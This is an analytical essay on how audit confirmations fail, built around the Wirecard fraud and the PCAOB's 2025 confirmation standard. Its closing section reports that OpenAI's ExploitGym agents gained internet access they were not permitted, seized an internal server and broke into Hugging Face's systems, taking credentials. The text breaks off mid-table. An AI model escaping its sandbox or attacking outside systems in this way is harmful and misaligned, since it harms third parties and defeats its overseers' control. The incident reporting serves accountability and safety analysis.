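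The second confirmation came the same day. *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025) reports Singapore prosecutors' account of how it was produced. Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, had sent Shanmugaratnam draft wording for balance confirmations earlier that month. Shanmugaratnam copied it onto Citadelle's letterhead and emailed three letters to EY, which confirmed receiving them. The letters covered three escrow accounts, each supposedly holding between €30 million and a little over €66 million.

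A hypothetical example shows why the second answer should not have settled the matter. Suppose the auditor initially sees a 20% chance that the money is missing. Suppose also that an honest trustee who holds the money will mistakenly deny it 2% of the time, and an accomplice who holds nothing will accidentally admit it 10% of the time. Once the company knows about a denial, a correction will follow in either case, so the correction is almost no evidence that the money exists. The denial is five times as likely if the money is missing, so the estimated chance that it is missing should rise from 20% to about 56%. Assumptions more favorable to the company give a smaller rise. But the estimate would fall only if honest trustees were more likely than dishonest ones to deny holding their clients' money, and it is hard to see why they would be.

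EY could have phoned Citadelle and asked which bank and account held the money, and who in the other department had written the first reply. It could also have asked for a bank statement. Instead it asked Wirecard for the explanation, which told the people running the fraud what had gone wrong and left them to repair it.

### One man and several letterheads

The letters continued for two more years. In May 2016 Bellenhaus asked Shanmugaratnam by email to confirm a further €41.5 million, with the wording already written. Bellenhaus told the Munich judges that in later years he made up bank statements and balance confirmations himself and passed them to Citadelle, which sent them on to EY.

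A Singapore district court convicted Shanmugaratnam on 22 September 2025 of 13 counts of falsifying accounts, one for each letter he issued between March 2016 and April 2018. He falsely stated in them that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion of Wirecard's money, a total across three financial years. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), the court found that he meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and that he wrote the letters to keep his business relationship with Marsalek, Bellenhaus and a British businessman, James Henry O'Sullivan. The court convicted O'Sullivan of instigating five of the letters. On 6 January 2026 it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to ten years and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal.

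Neither side at the trial disputed that Shanmugaratnam had known the contents were false. He said in his defence that he knew of no scheme to defraud anyone. O'Sullivan claimed that somebody had hacked his email and Telegram accounts and sent the messages about the letters. In the sentencing arguments, O'Sullivan's lawyer asked for a heavy fine or 16 weeks in prison, arguing that nobody had shown that his client profited (Alkhatib, 2025, *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years’ jail for S’porean*).

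EY also asked for confirmation of money that Strategic Corporate Investments was supposed to be holding for Wirecard. Strategic's only director was Shanmugaratnam's brother, Thilagaratnam, who had agreed to serve for $500 a month and stay out of running the company. O'Sullivan was the real owner. Shanmugaratnam prepared seven letters on Strategic's behalf, and his brother signed them without looking at the bank account. Thilagaratnam pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence and was sentenced to four weeks in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024).

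He is the clearest example of an uninformed confirmer. The largest figure in his letters, €54,718,880.76, is exactly what Wirecard had paid into Strategic's account between December 2014 and September 2015. Strategic had since passed the money on to others. Anyone who compared the letter with the old receipts would have found that the amounts matched, so even a genuine document could have supported a false balance.

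Each year the partners also confirmed to EY how much they owed Wirecard, and for 2018 they confirmed that they had no claims on the escrow money. But Citadelle provided secretarial services to about 30 of O'Sullivan's companies, including Senjo Group, one of the three partners. EY held letters from Citadelle, Strategic and Senjo that seemed to support one another, though Shanmugaratnam was connected to all three firms. The seven fictitious or front companies at McKesson had worked in much the same way 80 years earlier.

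### The bank that EY did not ask

Wirecard claimed that Citadelle kept the escrow money at OCBC, a Singapore bank. EY reportedly did not ask OCBC to confirm the balances in any year from 2016 to 2018. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and Citadelle, according to anonymous sources quoted in the Financial Times and repeated by Kahn. A senior auditor at a rival firm called checking a bank balance "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account with it.

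EY has answered that Singapore's bank secrecy laws prevented direct confirmation and that it was legally required to rely on the trustee. The argument has some merit. The account, had it existed, would have been in Citadelle's name, so OCBC would have owed secrecy to Citadelle and could properly have refused to answer EY. But a bank's customer can normally authorise the bank to reply. An honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse permission, and a refusal would itself have been a warning. EY's later conduct also weakens its argument. In 2020 it obtained confirmations in the banks' names for the supposed escrow accounts in the Philippines, although those were in a trustee's name too.

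How EY used Citadelle's letters is clearest for the 2018 accounts, which the parliamentary investigators examined in Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021). By then the partners were paying Wirecard almost nothing directly. PayEasy made one payment of about €15 million in the first quarter of 2018 and owed about €278 million at the end of the year. EY's team compared totals with the trustee's balance confirmation, without tracing any individual payment from an invoice to the trustee's account. They recorded that the cash testing was complete and had raised no objections.

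The confirmation for 2018 had visible faults. It gave no account numbers, although earlier ones had, and the investigators list two other inconsistencies. They found no sign in the file that anyone at EY had followed these up, or that the letter had come to EY directly. The file also listed Citadelle's director as secretary of Senjo's Singapore company, and they found no sign that EY had looked into a possible conflict of interest. EY had not written to any of the merchants either.

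Wirecard's bookkeeping made the comparison of totals even less informative. According to KPMG, the company had no record of individual payments into escrow. Each quarter the trustee sent a letter with a single balance, and Wirecard's accountants made one entry to bring the books up to that figure. KPMG later compared the books with the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY and found no differences. Differences were unlikely because the same trustee had supplied both numbers.

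Martin Wambach, who led the investigators, assumed that any audit work not documented had not been done. That is the profession's usual standard for reviewing audits, but someone could have made a phone call and not written it down. His team had about a month for the main report and less than three weeks for the addendum. They worked on EY's laptops in EY's Berlin office, and said they were not judging the audits as a whole. They also credited EY with studying the third-party business intensively.

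They criticized the sources of EY's evidence. According to Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard*, a person who read the main report while it was still secret said it lists about 11 occasions when EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. By this account, much of EY's evidence came from Wirecard's own written or spoken statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks. According to the addendum, Wirecard had handed the whole payment chain to its partners, so most of the evidence that any sale had happened came from them, and its value depended on their honesty.

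### What KPMG could not verify

Journalists were the first to contact the customers. In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal Wirecard documents that named 34 clients of one partner, and reported that it had tried to reach them. Eight had shut down before the date of the sales in the documents, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that each name was only a label for a group of hundreds of genuine merchants.

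The supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October to settle the matter. KPMG set a stricter standard than a normal audit does and tried to trace payments back to their origin. It asked for the real names behind the 34 labels, and for the partners' transaction data and contracts with merchants for 2016 to 2018, but received none of these. When it asked for OCBC's statements of the escrow accounts, it learned that Citadelle had ended the relationship in late 2019 and had stopped replying to Wirecard. Almost everything KPMG did receive was an electronic copy, and some of it arrived months after the request.

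On 27 April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not determine whether the partner revenue of 2016 to 2018 existed, which it called an obstacle to the investigation. This fell short of a finding of fraud, but it was a disaster for a company that had promised to refute its critics.

Some of the material that KPMG received looked very good. Wirecard gave it more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, the only month for which it could supply such data. KPMG compared the totals with the partners' statements and found differences of at most 0.017%. It reported, as an interim result, that it had seen nothing to cast serious doubt on the authenticity of the records. It also found 32 of the 33 companies that Wirecard named as the customers behind one partner's 2019 statements in public registers.

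In September 2026 the presiding judge in Munich said that the trial had produced no indication that the third-party business ever existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). If he is right, either somebody made up the 200 million records or the records described some other business. Both checks gave accurate results, but neither showed that the business existed. The data came from Wirecard's own platform and agreed with the statements of its own partners, and a company's entry in a register is no evidence that it bought anything. KPMG seems to have known this, because it planned to write to a sample of the merchants next.

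Citadelle had recommended an Asian law firm to succeed it as trustee, and the new trustee was said to have transferred the escrow balances in December 2019 to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). Wirecard's management board did not formally approve the appointment until 20 February 2020, about three months after the new trustee took over. KPMG again found no evidence that anyone had checked the law firm's reliability.

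Copies of statements from both Manila banks showed accounts in the trustee's name, each with an opening deposit of €1,000 and then one large transfer on 16 December. None mentioned Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 KPMG's staff visited the banks, and an employee at a branch of one bank told them that it held the money for Wirecard. In mid-March EY received confirmations in both banks' names that listed Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners, and it passed scans to KPMG.

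KPMG noticed that the balances one bank confirmed were €1,000 lower than those on its statements. KPMG was told that the confirmation covered only Wirecard's money and left out the trustee's opening deposit. That would make sense only if the bank kept track of who owned each part of the account, but its statements named only the trustee as owner.

KPMG did not accept the scans as proof. It wanted each bank to reply to KPMG directly, from the neutral department responsible for such requests. The replies had not arrived by the end of April. KPMG was told that the pandemic was the reason, and it reported that it could not judge whether the confirmations were reliable.

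### "Bogus"

EY had still not signed off the 2019 accounts. In mid-June 2020 it asked BPI to investigate documents stating that Wirecard had more than €800 million there. BPI's president, Cezar Consing, said in an interview for Inquirer's *BPI, BDO* (2020) that the bank told EY the certification was "bogus". Wirecard wasn't a client and had never placed any money with the bank. BDO also denied any relationship with Wirecard.

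Both banks found that the papers had some connection to their own staff. Consing said a very junior officer, an assistant manager, appeared to have helped create the document, and BPI suspended that person. The governor of the Philippine central bank said a marketing officer at BDO had fabricated a bank certificate for EY Germany and that BDO had dismissed the officer. BDO's chief executive said the employee had also forged the signatures of the bank's officers.

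On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion and that someone had supplied "spurious balance confirmations". It warned that lenders could call in up to €2 billion of loans if it did not publish audited accounts the next day. Markus Braun, the chief executive, said Wirecard might itself be the victim of a fraud. By the next morning its shares had fallen 71% in two days. The company soon conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency three days later, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*.

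A question to a bank ended this fraud, as it had at Parmalat. EY deserves some credit for asking it, although KPMG had already written that nobody had established whether the confirmations were genuine.

### Whether Wirecard beat the confirmation rule

Many people think Wirecard shows the limits of confirmation, because the auditors asked an outside party and it lied. EY has defended itself along these lines, calling the case "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud" involving parties in several institutions around the world. It said that even the most robust audit procedures might not uncover such a scheme.

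For the Singapore years this view has some support. EY wrote directly to Citadelle, and in 2016 Citadelle replied directly by email, which is more than Satyam's auditors managed. Citadelle was legally a separate company, and its director has been convicted of lying to auditors. Auditing standards also don't specify who must provide the confirmation when a trustee stands between the company and the bank. They call for a knowledgeable and independent source, and an auditor could argue that a trustee knows what it holds in trust.

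But the question was whether €150 million, and later much more, was in a bank, and the only party with an independent record of that was the bank. Citadelle's letter was, at best, one customer's statement of its own balance, which no auditor would accept in place of the bank's. So for 2016 to 2018 it is more accurate to say that EY did not apply the rule to the bank balance than that Wirecard defeated it. (EY's audits followed German standards. The American rule in force since 2025 expressly requires auditors to confirm cash.)

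The evidence was poor even for a trustee confirmation. The first reply contradicted the second. The trustee was not independent of the partners whose payments it was vouching for, and EY's file contained a document that showed the connection. Members of the Bundestag also criticized this part of EY's audit work. A paper on the website of Fabio De Masi, who sat on the inquiry committee, has a section on possible systemic weaknesses at EY and its failure to follow IDW PS 302, the German standard on third-party confirmations.

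Brian Fox, who founded the electronic confirmation service that helped to expose Peregrine, traces such cases to a simpler habit. He told Kahn that as an auditor he never checked the addresses clients gave him, and nobody told him to. He also says that Parmalat steered its auditors' request to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers, which would explain why Bank of America never saw it. Fox sells the electronic alternative, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but it fits Wirecard, which didn't need to fake an address at OCBC because the obvious person for its auditors to write to was an accomplice.

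The Philippine documents are better evidence for the pessimists. They carried the names of the right banks, and employees of those banks apparently helped to make them. One of those employees, or someone like them, may also have reassured KPMG at the branch, though nobody has established that. Fox says this is a familiar pattern. The insider rarely has the authority to confirm balances, so the fraud depends on directing the auditor to the wrong person. He adds that corrupt managers sometimes choose obscure foreign banks outside his company's network, and that the banks Wirecard named were outside it.

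This is a form of false address. The building was right, but the reply did not come from anyone who could answer for the bank. KPMG was right to defend against this by demanding an answer from the responsible department, and EY's inquiry exposed the forgeries in June. They had lasted about three months, compared with more than four years for Citadelle's letters, and Wirecard never obtained an audit opinion based on them.

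If EY had written to OCBC in 2016, Marsalek and Bellenhaus might have tried to recruit someone there, or moved the supposed money to Manila sooner. But they would have needed a new insider at every bank, and would have had to keep each auditor's letter away from that bank's proper department every year. In 2016 they failed to keep even one friendly trustee to their story.

### Sanctions and the Munich trial

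Germany's audit regulator, APAS, examined EY's audits of 2016 to 2018. In April 2023 it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies. It also penalised five individual auditors. The decision did not name EY. The loss of new business probably hurt the firm more than the fine, which was tiny next to the missing €1.9 billion.

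The criminal trial of Braun, Bellenhaus and von Erffa opened in Munich on 8 December 2022. They are charged with false accounting, fraud, market manipulation and breach of trust, and prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion. In February 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop some of the allegations and concentrate on the most serious, chiefly that the defendants had deceived a group of lenders led by Commerzbank with false figures. According to cash.ch's *Ankläger lassen einige Vorwürfe im Wirecard-Prozess fallen*, the court had already indicated that Braun might face 10 to 15 years in prison.

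Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the prosecution's case. Marsalek fled in 2020 and, according to research by the broadcaster ZDF and Der Spiegel, lives in Moscow under a false identity. Söller, in *Wirecard-Prozess*, calls Marsalek's absence the great flaw of the trial.

Braun denies the charges. He says that the partner business was real, that Marsalek and others stole its profits without his knowledge, and that he firmly believed the money was there. His lawyer, Theres Kraußlach, bases much of the defence on the failure of the outside checks, including EY's. A chief executive can thus also use false confirmations to argue that he believed what his auditors had certified. But Braun's account requires that real money was stolen, and the insolvency administrator has found no trace of any, according to cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht*. (German reports of the trial often give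 the missing sum as €1.7 billion, not €1.9 billion.) The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said in September 2026 that he saw no evidence of embezzlement either and that Braun's theory did not hold together.

In early December 2026, on the 298th day of hearings, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. The verdict could be delayed further because the prosecutors had not yet made their closing speech and Braun, who had been in custody for almost six and a half years, wanted a full day for his final statement.

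## The American confirmation rule in force since 2025

The missing money at Parmalat, Satyam and Wirecard was supposed to be cash, yet until 2025 the American standard on confirmation required auditors to confirm receivables but not cash. The receivables requirement went back to McKesson & Robbins. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said that the difference between the two "does not make sense", according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*. The PCAOB's release explaining the new rule cites Wirecard and a Mexican homebuilder whose auditors had not properly evaluated replies about its cash.

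The new rule is the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023). It replaced a text from 1992, when auditors mostly sent confirmation requests on paper. The PCAOB proposed a rewrite in 2010, which some commenters called too prescriptive, but never adopted it. A second proposal in December 2022 drew 46 comment letters. The SEC approved the final version on 1 December 2023, and it applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

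In PCAOB standards, "should" means that the auditor has to take a step unless there is a good reason not to. "Should consider" means only that the auditor has to think about the step and record the conclusion. The table matches the rule's main paragraphs to the five ways a confirmation can fail.

| Failure | Paragraphs | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| False address | .09, .18 | Determine that the request is properly addressed; take account of a reply from a different address |
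| Altered reply | .14–.18, Appendix B | Send and receive without the company; test any intermediary's controls |
| Colluding confirmer | .10, .11, .30 | Consider any known reason for bias; consider confirming side agreements |
| Uninformed confirmer | .08, .09, .12 | Write to someone who knows the fact; never rely on silence alone |
| Wrong object | .26, .27, .29, .30 | Choose items in light of the substance of the company's arrangements; consider asking about loans and guarantees |

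Paragraphs .11, .19 and .23 require the auditor to perform other procedures for an item if the auditor cannot find a suitable confirming party, cannot establish that a reply is reliable, or gets no reply. Most of the duties about addresses and alteration are firm, but most of those about collusion only require the auditor to consider the matter.

### Whom to ask, and at what address

Paragraph .09 requires the auditor to write to someone who knows the fact and to determine that the request is properly addressed, but it does not specify how to check the address. The requirement might not have prevented the NFA's mistake at Peregrine, because the NFA took the post office box from what looked like a bank's letter. In its release, the PCAOB gives the example of auditors who compare the addresses a company supplies with the street addresses and email domains on the confirming party's website.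 The Board left this example out of the rule because auditors might read it as the only step they could take.

In 2009, the Board asked whether it should require auditors to test addresses. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, answered that such matters belonged in guidance (GAO, 2009). In the later round of comments, one commenter argued that a requirement would not deter people intent on deceiving auditors. The Board replied that a correct address was "critically important" to the process, which is true but does not answer the objection.

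Looking up the bank's address independently makes this kind of fraud harder, though a determined deceiver can still build a false website or recruit someone at the bank. Wasendorf only rented a post office box, and that deceived the NFA for two years running. If the NFA had looked up the branch itself, he would have needed an accomplice at US Bank or a way to intercept its mail.

Another commenter wanted auditors to address every request to a named individual. The Board refused because auditors often have no contact with the confirming party's staff. The Wirecard case is a further reason for caution, because the bank employees who apparently helped make the Philippine documents had no authority to speak for their banks. An auditor who takes a name from the company's files is also relying on the company for the contact, as Peregrine's auditor did with a post office box.

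The Board also had to decide how strongly to recommend blank requests, which make the recipient look up the figure. Its proposal said they generally give more reliable evidence. Commenters pointed out that they take more effort and so get fewer replies, and one worried that criminals would send fake blank forms to collect people's bank details. The final standard does not require blank requests. Its note to paragraph .08 says they "may" give more reliable evidence and warns about lower response rates.

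The objection is a good one for small customers, but weaker for banks, which answer such requests routinely. The Wirecard case is also slight evidence for blank forms. EY's request to Citadelle in February 2016 seems to have left the figures out, and it got the only true answer Citadelle ever gave. The false letters a few weeks later followed wording that Marsalek had supplied.

Paragraph .12 bars auditors from relying on negative requests alone. Auditors may still use them alongside other work, for instance when the balances are small and similar, the risk is low and few disagreements are expected. The ban probably changes firms' manuals more than their practice. PCAOB staff found that some of the largest firms' manuals still allowed negative requests as the only test of an item, but believed that few if any of those firms used them that way.

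### Keeping the company out of the exchange

Under paragraphs .14 to .16, the outside auditor must select the items, send the requests directly to the confirming parties and receive the replies directly from them. The proposal had barred internal auditors from helping with these three tasks, and many of them objected because they took the ban as a slur on their objectivity. The Board denied any such intent and rewrote the passage as a list of what the outside auditor must do, which still excludes internal auditors from the tasks.

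A more serious objection was that the old standard already required auditors to keep control of requests and replies, and that inspectors kept finding faults because auditors did not follow it. Inspectors had found company staff sending requests or receiving replies. One commenter therefore expected the new standard to change little. The Board said it did not expect the faults to disappear, but the rule also had to deal with undetected frauds and new technology. The commenter was probably right about these faults. Satyam's auditors had the correct procedure in their own plan and still gave the requests to the company.

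Paragraph .22 is more useful because it says what to do after control has failed. If a reply goes to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor has to ask the confirming party to send it again directly. If no direct reply arrives, the auditor has to treat the request as unanswered. Under this paragraph, the bank letters that reached Satyam's auditors through the company would have counted as no reply.

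Spoken answers do not count as confirmation either, and the Board refused to make an exception for video recordings of calls. The spoken reassurance KPMG received at the Manila bank branch would not qualify. The rule also excludes honest answers, such as the US Bank manager's when he gave Peregrine's true balance by phone. An auditor may still weigh a spoken answer as other evidence, and an unexpected denial would matter.

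Paragraph .18 lists three signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a message:

- the reply comes from a different address than the one on the request;
- it has no signature or other identification;
- it contains nothing to show that the sender was answering the auditor's request.

Some commenters complained that replies often come from a different address for innocent reasons, such as a bank answering everything from one central mailbox. The Board said that the auditor could check this and move on. A bigger problem is that all three signs compare the reply with the request, so they can reveal interference between two genuine addresses but not fraud by someone who controls the address on the request. None of the three signs was present when Wasendorf returned the auditor's form from his post office box.

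### Intermediaries

Many American banks now answer confirmation requests only through an intermediary they have chosen. Appendix B therefore requires the auditor, before using an intermediary, to understand its controls against interception and alteration, determine that they work, and assess whether the company could override them, for instance through ownership, a business relationship or a contract. If the company could override them, the auditor may not use that intermediary. If the controls are faulty, the auditor may use it only after dealing with the risk by some means other than asking questions.

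Auditors usually rely on a SOC report for this, which is an independent accountant's report on a service firm's controls. If a SOC report shows that a control over who can log in did not work, the auditor could, according to the PCAOB's release, test other controls that make up for it or get computer logs showing that nobody had unauthorised access during the period. PCAOB staff had seen auditors evaluate SOC reports poorly and overlook the dates the reports covered.

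A good intermediary also helps with false addresses, which is an advantage over the post. If its controls include checking the addresses of confirming parties, and the auditor has tested those controls, the auditor may not need a separate check under paragraph .09. But many audits then depend on the same few firms, so an undetected weakness at one intermediary could affect many audits at once. Appendix B covers the risk of a company overriding an intermediary, but it can do little about a bank outside the intermediary's network. By Brian Fox's account, the banks that Wirecard named were outside the network.

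The company also keeps a role in the process. In an online bank confirmation, according to CPA Academy's *To Confirm or Not to Confirm*, the auditor or the client gathers the account details, and the auditor sends the request to the client for approval. The service then draws on the bank's data and sends the answer to the auditor. The client therefore learns which accounts the auditor is asking about and can delay the process, but it cannot change the answer. At Peregrine this step helped the regulators, because Wasendorf could not authorise the electronic request without exposing himself.

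### Cash, and reading the bank's own records

Paragraph .24 requires the auditor to confirm receivables and cash held by third parties, or to get evidence by directly accessing the outside party's own records. The requirement applies only if the account is significant, meaning there is a reasonable chance that it contains a material error. The auditor need not check every bank account, but has to consider how the company manages its cash and the substance of its arrangements with third parties (.26).

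The Center for Audit Quality (2023), an association of audit firms, objected that the proposed rule would require auditors to confirm cash without exception, whatever the level of risk. The Board added direct access as an alternative and pointed out that the duty applied only to significant accounts, but it did not exempt cash. Allowing direct access seems sensible, since the Board considers it at least as persuasive as a confirmation and the NFA had proposed it after Peregrine.

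The way the auditor gets access matters, though. In the release's example of direct access under paragraph .24, the bank gives the auditor credentials for read-only access to its website. Appendix C allows a looser fallback when a confirmation fails. After checking that the bank's website is genuine, the auditor may view the balance there using a login supplied by the company, or watch company staff log in. At Peregrine, Wasendorf had forged print-outs of such pages. The fallback is therefore weakest when the bank has not replied, which is also when the auditor has most reason for suspicion.

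Receivables do get an exemption. Retailers, hospital patients, utility customers and the federal government often do not answer confirmation requests. Under paragraph .25, an auditor who has had this problem before may instead use outside information that the company received, such as payments, shipping documents or signed contracts. The company's own records are not enough by themselves. Because the outside documents pass through the company, it could alter them before the auditor sees them. The PCAOB addressed that risk in 2024 with paragraph .10A of AS 1105, described earlier. But for a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year, AS 2310 first applied to the 2025 audit and .10A only to the 2026 audit.

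Paragraph .28 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee, the part of the company's board that oversees the audit, if cash or receivables carry a significant risk and the auditor has used neither confirmation nor direct access. Investor groups had wanted stricter limits on skipping confirmation, and many firms had opposed a special duty to report it.

Other standard-setters have not gone as far on cash. ISA 505 does not require auditors to confirm any particular account, as GAO noted in its letter, and a revised version is not due until 2028. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, writes the standards for audits outside the PCAOB's remit, such as those of most private companies. It proposed a new standard on external confirmations in February 2025, according to CalCPA (2026), the magazine of California's accountants. A headline in the Journal of Accountancy suggests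 that it has since updated its rules. The AICPA counts direct access as confirmation in some cases, for example when the bank gives the auditor the access codes. The PCAOB treats the two as separate, but this makes little practical difference for cash because paragraph .24 accepts both.

### The accomplice problem

Under paragraph .10, an auditor who "is aware" of information about the confirming party's motives, ability to answer or freedom from bias has to consider it, including who supplied it. The paragraph does not require the auditor to look for such information. Another PCAOB standard does require auditors to learn about the company's related parties, such as firms its managers own. That helps with hidden ownership, but it helps less with a supplier that simply needs the company's orders, like those that confirmed false amounts for US Foodservice.

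The PCAOB knows about this weakness. A footnote to its release cites a fraud standard that warns auditors that a colluding third party may send them a false confirmation. It also cites 2011 staff guidance on emerging markets, which says auditors should evaluate whether the company's managers have influence over the person who will reply, particularly if the company is that person's main customer. This advice is better than paragraph .10 because it applies even when nothing looks suspicious, but the Board did not put it in the new standard's main text.

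Under paragraph .30, when a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk, the auditor should consider asking the other party about the transaction's terms, including any side agreements the auditor has reason to suspect. This can help if an honest supplier signed a balance without thinking about a separate discount. But a supplier that knowingly signs a false balance can also sign a false statement that no side letter exists.

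GAO also argued that requiring confirmations could make collusion harder to find, because auditors would spend their time on letters and too little on assessing whether a customer might be lying for the company. It cited research that found a significant number of cases of collusion between companies and their customers in SEC enforcement releases. But GAO opposed any fixed requirement, and it offered no evidence that auditors would use the time saved to look for collusion. Its point about false comfort still has some merit. The PCAOB's 2022 draft had said that, where there is a risk of fraud, confirmation evidence is generally more persuasive than evidence from other procedures alone. The Board deleted that statement after commenters warned that it would create unrealistic expectations.

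These paragraphs might not have led EY to contact the bank in the Wirecard audit. EY wrote to Citadelle directly and received signed letters from Citadelle's own email, so it would have seen no warning signs under paragraphs .16 and .18. Paragraph .24 covers cash held by any third party, and the Board wanted it to cover more than banks, so Citadelle could have qualified under the paragraph's wording as the party to ask.

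Other paragraphs would also have made the fraud harder to hide. EY's file listed Citadelle's director as secretary of a company belonging to one of the partners, which is the sort of information paragraph .10 covers. Citadelle's first reply, that it held no money, would have been an exception under paragraph .20. The auditor generally has to examine external information to dismiss an exception, so an explanation from Wirecard's head of accounting would not have been enough. The PCAOB also warns in its release that if a restriction on access to one party leads the auditor to ask another, the restriction may cast doubt on the second party's evidence. EY has cited such a restriction, Singapore's bank secrecy laws, to explain its reliance on Citadelle.

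An auditor who took these warnings seriously would probably have asked for evidence from OCBC. But the warnings existed only because Citadelle's first reply contradicted its second and because its tie to a partner was on file. If an accomplice has no visible connection to the company and gives consistent replies, AS 2310 offers the auditor very little help. It does not require confirmation from a second party with its own record of the same money, which is the defence most likely to work against such an accomplice.

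According to the release, one commenter wanted to delete "independent" from paragraph .08 of AS 1105, which ranks evidence, arguing that evidence from a confirming party is not truly independent. The Board kept the word but said the paragraph was not "a definitive statement" about the independence of such evidence.

### How often confirmations find anything

The PCAOB acknowledges in its release that there is little data on how auditors use confirmation, and describes its economic analysis as largely qualitative. It expects both the costs and the benefits to be relatively modest, partly because some of the large firms already confirmed cash. Some smaller firms' manuals did not discuss confirming cash, so the rule will probably change more at those firms.

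Much of what the release says about the research comes from a 2008 review by Paul Caster, Randal Elder and Diane Janvrin. They concluded that confirming receivables can provide good evidence that a debt exists, but that confirmation provides limited evidence for many of management's other claims. The main obstacles were low response rates, mistakes by the people replying, and a tendency to report errors in one direction more readily than the other. The release adds that response rates seem to be falling, based on anecdotes and some research. Fear of phishing is one likely reason, because banks and other companies now tell customers not to answer unexpected letters about their accounts.

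For fraud, the evidence comes mostly from enforcement cases. Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010) examined SEC releases involving confirmations in *Enforcement release evidence on the audit confirmation process*. The 2008 review had found auditors who failed to authenticate replies, customers who colluded with managers, and undisclosed side agreements. These cases show how confirmation fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. The SEC writes a release when a fraud has come to light and the agency blames someone, so the cases leave out frauds that a confirmation stopped early and frauds that nobody has found.

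Studies of ordinary errors disagree on how often confirmation detects them, but they show that it misses some of the errors in the accounts it covers. Armitage found that working auditors overestimate the detection rate.

Even an agreed detection rate would not transfer easily to fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a company's invoices are false and the auditor confirms a random sample of 50. The sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one false invoice. If each recipient of a false invoice objects only 30% of the time, the auditor still has a 78% chance of receiving at least one objection. A larger sample can therefore make up for a low detection rate when customers make their mistakes independently. If the company invented the customers and answers their letters, the detection rate is zero for every false invoice, and a larger sample doesn't help.

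Missing replies are another gap. The release gives an example in which an auditor samples 50 invoices and gets 45 satisfactory replies. The auditor resolves two of the missing five by other means and may do no further work on the last three, but only after treating them as completely false and projecting that error onto all the receivables. If the invoices are of equal size and the receivables total $100 million, the assumed error is $6 million. The auditor may stop there only if that amount, added to the other errors found, would not change the conclusion about the accounts. This is reasonable when real customers fail to reply. It works less well if the customers don't exist, because the three unconfirmed invoices may then be the only visible part of a larger group of false ones, and the projection assumes that the other replies are honest.

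## The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions: a developer's account against the other side's records

An auditor of an AI developer can sometimes check a second party's records, as EY could have checked OCBC's. AI agents (models that can run commands and use websites by themselves) sometimes act on other people's computers, whose owners usually keep logs for their own purposes.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how far such logs can be trusted. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the first intrusion before OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. In the second, OpenAI's records contained evidence of an intrusion into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that the portal's operators had not noticed.

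### How OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can attack software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it, and from 11 to 13 July hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system ran an attack over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had more than 17,000 logged events but did not know which model was behind them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that OpenAI identified the model on 21 July.

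OpenAI's own records contained warnings from weeks before the breach, which it listed in a technical report published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

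On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems finally started the right investigation. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair.

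This was a good confirmation, though nobody had planned it as one. Hugging Face had treated those two credentials as stolen before OpenAI asked about them. The answer also went against OpenAI's interest. Few companies would falsely admit that their own agents carried out an attack, just as few banks would falsely acknowledge a debt.

### What each investigator had to work with

Hugging Face followed its disclosure with a technical timeline in late July. On 26 August, alongside OpenAI's report, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and Redwood Research (an AI safety research group) published a joint analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

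| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 17,600 recovered actions | Its own logs, the agents' transcripts, and files they stored outside | More than 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts |
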